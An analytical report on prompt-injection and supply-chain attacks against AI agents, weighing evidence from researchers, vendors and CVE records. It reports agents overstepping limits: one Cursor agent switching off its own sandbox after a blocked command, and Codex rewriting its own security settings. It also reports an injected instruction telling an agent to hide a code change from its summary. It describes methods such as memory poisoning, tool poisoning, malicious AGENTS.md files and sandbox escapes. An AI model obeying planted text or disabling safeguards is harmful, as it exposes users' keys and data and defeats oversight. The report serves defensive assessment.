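Some later attacks, like the one that exploited the flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app, plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) describes four attacks that researchers published within ten days in July 2026. In one, the attacker emails false instructions, which the assistant stores and keeps using. In August, the security company Forcepoint published a threat model for the same problem on web pages. In it, hidden text becomes a "fact" that the agent retrieves weeks later in an unrelated task, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

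Because of the delay, somebody who investigates a leak in March will look at what the agent read in March, but it may have read the poisoned page in January. Deleting the page or email doesn't remove the note from the agent's memory. Memory can also bring together the three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta" when no single session has all of them. The agent may read an untrusted page in one task and get access to private data and a way to send it out only in a later one.

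Delay also gives the attack more chances to fail. The program has to save the text, a later search has to retrieve it, and the model has to treat it as an instruction. Few laboratory studies run long enough to measure how often all three happen. The July email attack is a demonstration. Forcepoint's work is a threat model, an analysis of what could happen, so it falls below the lowest of the five grades. Neither has a documented victim. The specialists Vedomosti cites favour extra checks on agents' actions but concede that these would slow the agents down.

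### What people have planted on public web pages

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. To find out what others attempt, security companies have searched the web for pages that contain instructions to AI systems.

The widest search is Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), which used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion English-language pages every month. A first pass picked out pages with typical injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results. This sorting was necessary because most of the matching pages were articles about prompt injection. For example, a Unit 42 article on its own field research opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it discusses.

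Much of what remained was harmless or merely self-interested:

- jokes, such as an order to change the agent's tone of voice;
- guidance on how to summarise the page;
- attempts to get assistants to recommend a business over its competitors;
- attempts to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

A small number of pages tried to steal data, and a few asked the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and that most of the pages came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It found little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious pages became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

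Google's search of Common Crawl for typical phrases would have missed an attack like EchoLeak. Aim Labs' email did not mention AI and read like office mail, and it would have been in a private mailbox, which no web archive covers. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. Google's study therefore describes careless attackers on the open web better than careful ones who choose their victims.

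Forcepoint searched live sites for similar phrases in the same month and published ten examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that sought a $5,000 PayPal payment and included complete instructions for making it. Because the text was so specific, Forcepoint's researcher called it a weaponised payload meant for immediate use. The wording is reasonable evidence of what the attacker wanted, but it doesn't show that an agent ever paid. Another example aimed a file-deletion command at coding assistants. A third demanded a secret key but referred to a "flag", the usual word for the prize in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in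 the wild* (2026) compares the two studies and notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used telemetry from its own detection systems to count 22 techniques for hiding or disguising injected text. Its main example is a scam page advertising "military glasses", which contained 24 separate injections. They were hidden in invisible type, behind the page background, and in code that assembled the text only after the page had loaded. Each was an instruction to an automated ad checker to approve the advertisement. The page's maker had put effort into it and was trying to make money, so this is an observed attempt by a real adversary.

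Unit 42 describes such injection as "actively weaponized" and ranks the attempts by severity, up to "critical" for attempts to destroy data. The ranking reflects what each attacker wanted, so a "critical" injection may be a crude sentence that every current model ignores. Unit 42 says it has limited information about which techniques succeed and knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad checker in use.

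Zscaler, also a security company, found a site that offered a Python software library and charged human visitors for a fake developer key. Text hidden off the screen instructed AI agents to pay the fee themselves, in cryptocurrency worth a few dollars. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. Payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are usually public, so the researchers could check for victims. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site requested. Zscaler traced ten repositories to the same person. Several used other pretexts for small payments, such as settling a copyright dispute.

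These studies document at least some observed attempts, where earlier evidence came from demonstrations. None of them documents a successful theft from somebody's agent, because a web page reveals only what its author intended. Confirming that an attack worked would require the logs of the agents that visited the page.

### Injection tools for sale

By the summer of 2026, criminals were also advertising prompt injection tools. The email-security company Proofpoint found them on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the same development.

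Bitsight, which collects intelligence on such forums, followed 16 of them from February to August. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP together rose by 67%. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the growth concerned injection. Forum mentions are also a poor measure of the number of attacks. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, which Bitsight attributes partly to police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

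Forum sellers have every reason to exaggerate, so an advertisement is proof that a seller expects customers but not that the tool works. If it does work, a subscription would let less skilled people attempt an attack like EchoLeak, which took a specialist team some effort to assemble. I would give these reports less weight than an observed attempt until somebody catches one of the tools in use against a target.

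### Why a low success rate can still mean compromise

Zscaler also ran its payment trap in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It gave an agent a browser and a means of payment, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it with 26 models. Four of the models paid, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models.

Four out of 26 is about 15%, but this is the share of models, not the chance that an attempt will succeed. An agent built on one of the four might pay on most visits, while one built on another model might never pay. The test also used a simple trap that was not adjusted to any particular model. Defences often fail once attackers adapt, so this result is better read as a minimum.

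Where a success rate per attempt is available, even a low one can mean that an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and the chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

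| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can make a thousand attempts. Cutting the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs ten times as many emails on average, which may deter someone who writes each one by hand but hardly matters to someone using a script.

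Real attempts are seldom independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If 1% of a company's assistants run an old model that always follows hidden instructions, and the rest never do, a single attempt on a randomly chosen assistant succeeds 1% of the time. A hundred attempts on that same assistant also have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attempt doesn't change which model it runs. If the 24 injections in the scam advertisement were independent and each had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 21% of the time. But they all gave the same instruction to the same checker, and a model that recognised one as an attack would probably be less likely to follow the others. Failed attempts can also alert a defender, who then blocks the sender.

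The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from failed attempts. LayerX needed three hours to get past Anthropic's patch. Zenity struggled to make Gemini open a malicious address but succeeded after splitting the address into pieces for the model to reassemble. Later attempts like these are more likely to succeed than the first, so the overall risk can be well above 63%.

If a large organisation receives 10,000 emails that each have a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independent attempts would succeed at a fairly steady rate, while dependent ones might all fail for a year and then succeed thousands of times in the week after somebody finds a wording that works.

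A published rate may also refer to the model alone or to the whole product. In EchoLeak, the model did everything the attacker asked, but the data would not have leaked if Copilot's link filter had recognised one more way of writing a link. To find out how often its own data would leak, a company has to test its own installation with the filters and permissions it actually uses.

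## Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

A coding agent reads, writes and runs software on a developer's machine or build system. Unlike the office assistant, which could only search mail and files or send messages, it usually has a terminal, where it can run almost any program with the developer's permissions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists what is often within reach on such a machine: source code, server keys, cloud tokens, logged-in browser sessions and the right to publish packages that other people install. The agent also regularly reads text written by strangers, including bug reports, code comments and documentation, as part of its work.

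Two safeguards limit what that text can make the agent do. The program can ask the developer to confirm risky actions, and it can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can use. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, thinks developers still need the confirmations because he could reliably trick even the most resistant model he tested.

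A coding agent can undermine both safeguards because it can write files. Some project files contain the agent's own settings, and others determine what programs outside the sandbox will run.

### Changing the agent's own settings

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant in Microsoft's code editors, run commands without the user's approval. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder, and it saved the changes immediately without asking. One of those files held the project's editor settings, where an experimental setting could turn off every confirmation. In the test described in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger put instructions in a source-code file. Copilot read the file, changed the setting and ran a command that opened the calculator, which researchers usually use as a harmless way to show that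 they could have started any program.

Rehberger expected the same instructions to work if they came from a web page or an MCP server's reply. A version written in invisible characters worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused to follow it. He also found other files that Copilot could misuse, including lists of automatic tasks and the settings of other coding agents in the same project, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another.

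Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August under the number CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), also credits Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with finding the flaw. The advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different editor. A company that checked its machines against the advisory alone could have overlooked VS Code.

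Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, asked for approval before the agent edited sensitive configuration files but not before it created one. According to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the flaw affected projects that didn't yet have a file listing their MCP servers. That file can include the command that starts each server, so an agent that adds an entry also chooses a program for Cursor to run. Aim Labs, which had also found EchoLeak, discovered the flaw and named it CurXecute. In its scenario, the agent is connected to a tool that fetches outside data, and the attacker's instructions arrive in that data.

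The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) reports that the flaw was fixed in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, but NVD lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable. Users who relied only on the news report may have updated to a version that was still vulnerable.

### Opening a repository

The attacks on Copilot and Cursor work only if the model follows an instruction. A repository, the shared folder that holds a software project, can also cause an attacker's code to run without influencing the model. Editors and coding agents read a project's configuration when they open it, and some of the settings specify programs to start.

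Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks at startup whether the user trusts the folder. Until version 1.0.111, it could run code from the project before the user answered. The user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, according to MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59536. Anthropic's advisory, copied in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), thanks an outside researcher for reporting the flaw. Users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. A related flaw, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), let Yarn plugins in the project run before the user accepted the dialog. It affected machines with a recent version of Yarn, a program that manages JavaScript packages.

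In both cases, the code ran before the user had answered the question. Anthropic's fix makes the code wait for the answer, but a user who then accepts may be allowing the project's author to run programs on the machine, and few people are likely to realize this.

Attackers have planted malicious configuration for coding tools. Google Cloud describes a task file in a folder named "coding-challenge" that made an editor download and run code when somebody opened the project. The name suggests a fake test for job applicants. The file had been uploaded to VirusTotal, where PromptLock was also found, and antivirus programs missed it for several days. Unlike PromptLock, it has been linked to real attackers. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google associates it with a group it tracks. This is good evidence that an adversary intended to use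 the file, but not that anyone fell victim to it. The toolkit of the Miasma worm, which steals developers' credentials, can plant configuration or instructions for fifteen coding tools, by Vaughan's (2026) count.

### Safeguards that let the attacker in

Cursor has a mode in which the agent runs commands from an approved list without asking the user. Before version 2.3, the agent could also run some commands built into the shell, the program behind the terminal, even if they weren't on the list. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-22708, explains that an injection could use these commands to change environment variables, which are named values that programs consult when they run, for example to decide which helper program to use. Once the attacker has changed one of these values, the next approved command runs his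 code.

The developer may have made no mistake in drawing up the list of automatically approved commands. A command that shows the versions of a project is normally harmless, but the attacker had changed the conditions in which it ran. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), the finder's report, says that the bypass worked even when the list was empty. Having commands on the list made the attack easier because Cursor automatically approved the ones the attacker needed, according to Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's 2026 report.

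The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, was supposed to let the agent write only in the folder where the user had started the session. But the model also named a working folder for each command, and the program could treat that folder as the boundary. The model could therefore get permission to write elsewhere on the disk by naming a folder there. OSV's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's advisory for CVE-2025-59532, adds that the flaw did not affect the sandbox's block on network access. OpenAI's fix sets the boundary from the user's starting folder, regardless of which folder the model names. The fix is a small example of treating the model as an untrusted component, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends for agents in general.

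In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published seven more ways around such boundaries in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write, which a program outside the sandbox later ran. In one Cursor case, the agent altered the copy of the Python interpreter in the project folder. An editor extension outside the sandbox then ran that copy while looking for Python installations, so a check on the agent's own commands would have found nothing wrong.

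Sometimes the agent removes the safeguard on its own. In tests of Cursor's built-in browser by the company Forever Security, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved it with one keypress. The sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the attack doesn't work every time and that Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever disclosed it.

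### Versions, scores and signs of exploitation

| CVE | Product | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | 17.14 before 17.14.12 | 17.14.12 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | before 1.3.9 | 1.3.9 | 8.5, 8.6 or 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | before 1.0.111 | 1.0.111 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-22708 | Cursor | before 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.2 or 9.8 |
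| CVE-2025-59532 | Codex CLI | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | 0.39.0 | 8.6 |

The two Cursor flaws have several severity scores because different organisations scored them, under different versions of CVSS. For CVE-2025-54135, SecurityWeek gives 8.6, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists both 8.5 and 9.8. For the flaw in the approved-command list, the CVE record lists the attack complexity as high and gives a score of 7.2. Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, lists the complexity as low and gives 9.8 in *CVE-2026-22708*. Anyone who patches in order of score would treat the same flaw as urgent or fairly ordinary, depending on which database they use.

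Evidence of exploitation is thin. CISA adds its own assessment to many CVE records, and for four of these five flaws it entered "none" under exploitation. The exception is CVE-2025-54135, whose NVD description mentions no attack either. But CISA made each of the four entries within about a day of publication, and the one for the approved-command flaw within sixteen minutes. Hardly anybody could have reported an attack by then, so the entries show little more than that the flaws were new. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) was updated as late as February 2026, but CISA's assessment in it still dates from the day after publication. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) likewise shows the Codex assessment from September 2025.

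A successful attack of this kind could also be hard to recognise afterwards. The command runs under the developer's account, on a machine where unusual commands are common. An investigator who discovers that keys were stolen may never look at a comment the agent read.

### The file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, which sells software that monitors coding agents, reported an attack on a customer's computer. Its software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Forever traced the instruction to install it to a text file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents a project's rules, such as how to run its tests. This one was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According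 to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package.

Forever found one file aimed at OpenAI's Codex and one installation, which it stopped before any damage. The case is therefore an observed attempt. Others have publicly documented the campaign behind the package, and npm has removed the package, but only Forever has described the file and the blocked session.

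Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever assumes that a website saved it to Downloads, which some browser settings allow without asking the user. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* also presents this as an assumption, but reports that the file contained instructions to steal session tokens. Help Net Security's fuller account attributes the token theft to a second file, which Forever's researchers wrote for a later test.

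The figures in most of the headlines came from those later tests. The researchers opened Codex in a folder containing the customer's file and gave it an unrelated task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the package named in the file. Most runs used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would start the attacker's program.

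The researchers needed a different attack for Claude Code. In a file named CLAUDE.md, they presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude made the change about half the time, and with a captured token the researchers could use the account as its owner. They also got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) instead gives 50% as the rate for running remote code, a more serious outcome than changing a setting.

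The 90% and 50% rates can't show how much safer one product is than the other, because the files, goals and definitions of success differ. Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool, and the need for a new attack is better evidence of that than the percentages are. Both rates also assume that the file is already in place and that the user starts the agent in the file's folder. For Codex, the user must also have worked there before, because Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders.

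About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. These customers buy software to monitor their agents, so they may use agents more than most developers do.

Independent checks cover only parts of the attack. According to Clubic, the news site BleepingComputer tried a harmless demonstration page, and it saved a file to the Downloads folder. This shows that the delivery method Forever proposed can work, but not that it was the one used. The test also didn't cover what an agent does with the file.

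Two other groups have shown that the same agents will follow instructions in a project's text. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library that the company's security testers built. When Codex installed it, the library wrote its own AGENTS.md file, with instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary.

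In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested Codex and Claude Code with an ordinary README, the introductory text found in nearly every project. The README recommended a script as a routine security check. When the researchers asked the agents to test the project's security, the agents ran the script, which started a hidden program. Both products were in optional modes that automatically approve commands a classifier rates as safe. *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the same text worked unchanged on four models. In some runs, the newer models detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. These results make Forever's account more believable but don't confirm its rates.

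Help Net Security's article on the Downloads case includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest is OpenAI's response to NVIDIA that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library. This is fair for NVIDIA's attack, because someone who controls a library the developer installs can already run code, but it doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

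### Flaw or intended behaviour?

Forever's researchers wrote that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". In their view, an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. They therefore advise users to keep agents out of Downloads and to check any instruction file they didn't write before an agent reads it.

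This position is defensible. An agent that ignored a project's instructions would be much less useful, and developers have always taken a similar risk when they run a stranger's build script. A vendor has to set a boundary somewhere, and asking the user is at least a clear one. The security company PromptArmor likewise calls its own attack on Codex's automatic approval "not a security vulnerability". OpenAI had already warned that the feature can make mistakes, so a user who turns it on accepts that risk.

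The weak point is the user's consent. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes the agent unusable, "so everyone just hits ‘Trust’". Consent to a folder also covers files that arrive later. A developer who once trusted the Downloads folder has in effect approved an AGENTS.md that a website saves there months later. Somebody who trusts one folder also probably doesn't mean to let its contents change an agent's settings for the whole computer.

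Vendors have not been consistent about what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft treated Copilot's ability to switch off its own confirmations as one. Codex rewrote its own settings in Forever's tests, with much the same result for the user, yet even the researchers who found this behavior call it intended. Unlike Copilot, Codex was following instructions in a file it is designed to obey. That difference matters when deciding who is at fault, but requiring a separate confirmation for any change to security settings would interrupt both attacks, unless the developer approves that out of habit too.

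Forever's work on built-in browsers led to the same disagreement. In Claude Desktop, VS Code and Codex, one click on a local file in a malicious project let that file read the rest of the disk, including keys and tokens. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the user had been asked to trust the folder. Anthropic rejected Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. If both reports described the same problem, the decision depended on who read them or how they were presented. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

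Three companies responded differently to one weakness that Pillar found. Docker, which many developers use to run software in isolated containers, has a background service with wide access to the machine. Agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach this service and have it do what their sandboxes forbade. Cursor rated the problem as high severity and patched it. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI, which makes Codex, called it informational because access requires a network permission that the user must grant, and Google documented it as intended behaviour in Gemini CLI.

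A flaw that the vendor accepts usually gets a CVE number, which lets customers' scanning software find outdated copies and lets CISA add the flaw to its KEV catalogue if somebody exploits it. Behaviour that the vendor calls intended normally gets no number unless another authority assigns one. JFrog, a software company, assigned the number for another flaw in Codex CLI, according to OSV's *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025).

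Even flaws that vendors have accepted may go without a CVE for some time. Only one of Pillar's seven findings had a CVE when the series was announced. Two more had been patched and were awaiting CVEs, including a Codex flaw for which the finders had received a high-severity bounty. A table that Black Hat (2026) published with a talk on command injection lists four reported flaws and two CVEs for Claude Code, three reported flaws and no CVEs for Cursor, and one reported flaw and no CVEs for Codex. A buyer who compared only the CVEs would conclude that, of the three products, only Claude Code had a problem.

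The AGENTS.md file came from a real attacker and reached a customer's machine. The records of the five CVEs in the table don't show that any of those flaws was used this way. The file has no CVE number, so a company that learns about threats to its coding agents only through CVE alerts would not have heard of it.

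## Malicious tools, skills and packages

The file in the Downloads folder contained only text, which was meant to make a coding agent install a package containing ordinary malware. News reports tend to call both the text and the package supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks through something the victim gets from a supplier, but the two work differently. In a third kind of attack, malware uses an agent it finds on the victim's machine.

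- Malicious code in a tool or package runs when somebody installs or uses it, like the code in any other program.
- Malicious instructions in a skill or a tool's description do nothing unless a model follows them.
- Some malware reaches the machine in a conventional way, then starts the victim's own agent and gives it a task.

A scanner that looks for dangerous code may miss a malicious skill written in plain English. Even a model that refused every hostile instruction would not stop malicious code that runs outside the model.

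### One line in an email tool

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, was copying every message to an outside address. The server let agents send mail through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. Koi calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

According to Koi, the developer took the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the BCC field, hidden from the other recipients. The agent used the tool as before and received the usual confirmation. The attack contained no hidden instruction that the model could have refused, and a conventional program with the same line would have leaked the same mail.

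Postmark confirms the fifteen versions and the backdoor. It had not published its own MCP server on npm, so users had no official package there to choose over the impostor. Koi's software detected a change in the package's behaviour between versions. When Koi asked the developer to explain, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new downloads, but copies already installed would keep forwarding mail.

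Malicious code of this kind gets no CVE. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) belongs to a separate series of records for malicious packages.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the attacker, but presents this as a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, counted those as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at about 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Some of those downloads must have been of clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times.

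Neither Koi nor Postmark names an organisation whose email was stolen. The code would have worked on anyone who sent email through it, so theft is likely, but the case counts as an observed attempt until a victim comes forward.

### Instructions in skills and tool descriptions

When an agent calls a tool on an MCP server, a company can log the request and the reply. A skill leaves no such record, because its text goes straight into the model's input and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. The security company Noma makes this distinction in a white paper and argues that most organisations control only the part they can observe, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

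An MCP server can also influence the model through its tools' descriptions, which users don't normally see. The descriptions are part of the model's input, so a hostile one can affect the model even if the agent never calls that tool. This method is known as tool poisoning. Own Your AI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Invariant Labs in which a malicious server used it to steal a user's entire WhatsApp history.

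The largest reported case of malicious skills involves ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Own Your AI reports 341 malicious skills in January 2026, more than 9,000 installations, and stolen API keys. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* instead cites Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, which counted 1,184 skills in a coordinated campaign called ClawHavoc. The higher count may include skills found later, or Antiy may have used broader criteria.

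Both accounts are second-hand, and Obot sells software for managing MCP servers. They are reasonable evidence that people published many harmful skills, but much weaker evidence of what happened to the users. An installation count doesn't measure how often an agent loaded a skill or followed its instructions. A skill can also include code, so a "malicious skill" doesn't always contain malicious instructions.

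Obot argues that a malicious skill is worse than a malicious npm package because it inherits all of the agent's permissions and can also manipulate the model. The point about manipulation is sound, but an npm package normally runs with its user's permissions too, and on a developer's machine those are often just as extensive.

### What Ox Security counted

Ox Security, which sells software for checking companies' code and the components they use, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI (the public library of Python packages), MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these shares for the components that Ox flagged:

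| What Ox found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

"Flagged" appears to mean that Ox's analysis marked a component as suspicious, which is a lower standard than a person confirming that it is malicious. The percentages are shares of the flagged components, not of everything Ox analysed. If a company flagged 100 of 10,000 servers and found injection in 22% of those flagged, it would have found injection in 0.22% of all the servers.

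Published rates for all scanned servers are much lower, although they measure different things. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, found deceptive display codes in the output of 0.8% of the MCP servers it scanned. These codes can make a terminal show the user something different from what the agent reported.

The 0% for skills is expected, since loading a skill normally means reading text. A scanner that examines only what runs on installation would miss every skill that Ox flagged. Of the flagged skills, 44% told agents to send data out. This is far more than the share with injection or tool poisoning, so Ox must have classed some of these instructions as something else. A skill for filing expense claims also has to send data somewhere, so whether such an instruction is malicious depends on the destination and on what the user agreed to.

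Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. This probably refers to MCP servers, since Infosecurity Magazine gives the figure directly after two others about them. It must cover only flagged or malicious servers, because four-fifths of all MCP servers can hardly be malicious. If these servers were malicious from the start, unlike postmark-mcp, a tool that looks for changes between versions, as Koi's did, would have no clean version to compare. But the first version Ox observed may not have been the first one published, so some servers may have turned malicious before Ox began watching them.

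Unlike the study's other findings, its figure for where MCP servers run doesn't depend on how Ox recognises an attack. The study found that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers can't check the code. Someone who installs an npm package at least has a copy to examine, but the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour without issuing a new version.

### Malware that puts the victim's agent to work

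In August 2025 an attacker published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script collected credentials and posted them to a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account, according to the Nx maintainers' advisory.

The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other sensitive files. The attacker could describe the search in ordinary language instead of programming all of it, and a program the developer had installed and trusted would carry it out. The Nx attack had real victims, unlike PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET announced the same week.

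The harm is confirmed, because the stolen credentials were visible in public repositories. The agents' contribution is less clear. The script also used conventional code to take access tokens and other secrets, and would have done so on a machine with no agent. Where there was an agent, it could refuse the request or miss the files. The case shows that a criminal used victims' agents, but the total number of leaked credentials would overstate what those agents did.

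A month earlier, an attacker had added similar code to Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. The code was meant to start Amazon's agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it to customers in version 1.84, but said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

The Amazon Q case is therefore a confirmed compromise of a product and an observed attempt against its users, with no known damage. Amazon had the most to lose from a different explanation, but others can easily check a published extension for a syntax error. The error offers little reassurance, because the attacker had already got past Amazon's review and release process, and a version without the mistake would have reached users the same way.

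### How the LiteLLM compromise worked

LiteLLM lets software send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy depend on it, so people can install it without choosing to. In March 2026 attackers used it to distribute malware that did not involve prompt injection.

They began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the attacker had abused an automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub project. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that the Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but Aqua disclosed on 22 March that the attacker had got back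 in.

LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check whenever it built its own software. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses that turned this check into a way in:

- LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so the build system fetched a compromised one.
- All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
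- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, among them a token for PyPI.

The attacker used that token to bypass LiteLLM's build system and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed soon afterwards by version 1.82.8. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in a proxy component file and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even in projects that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that it installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run a company's applications.

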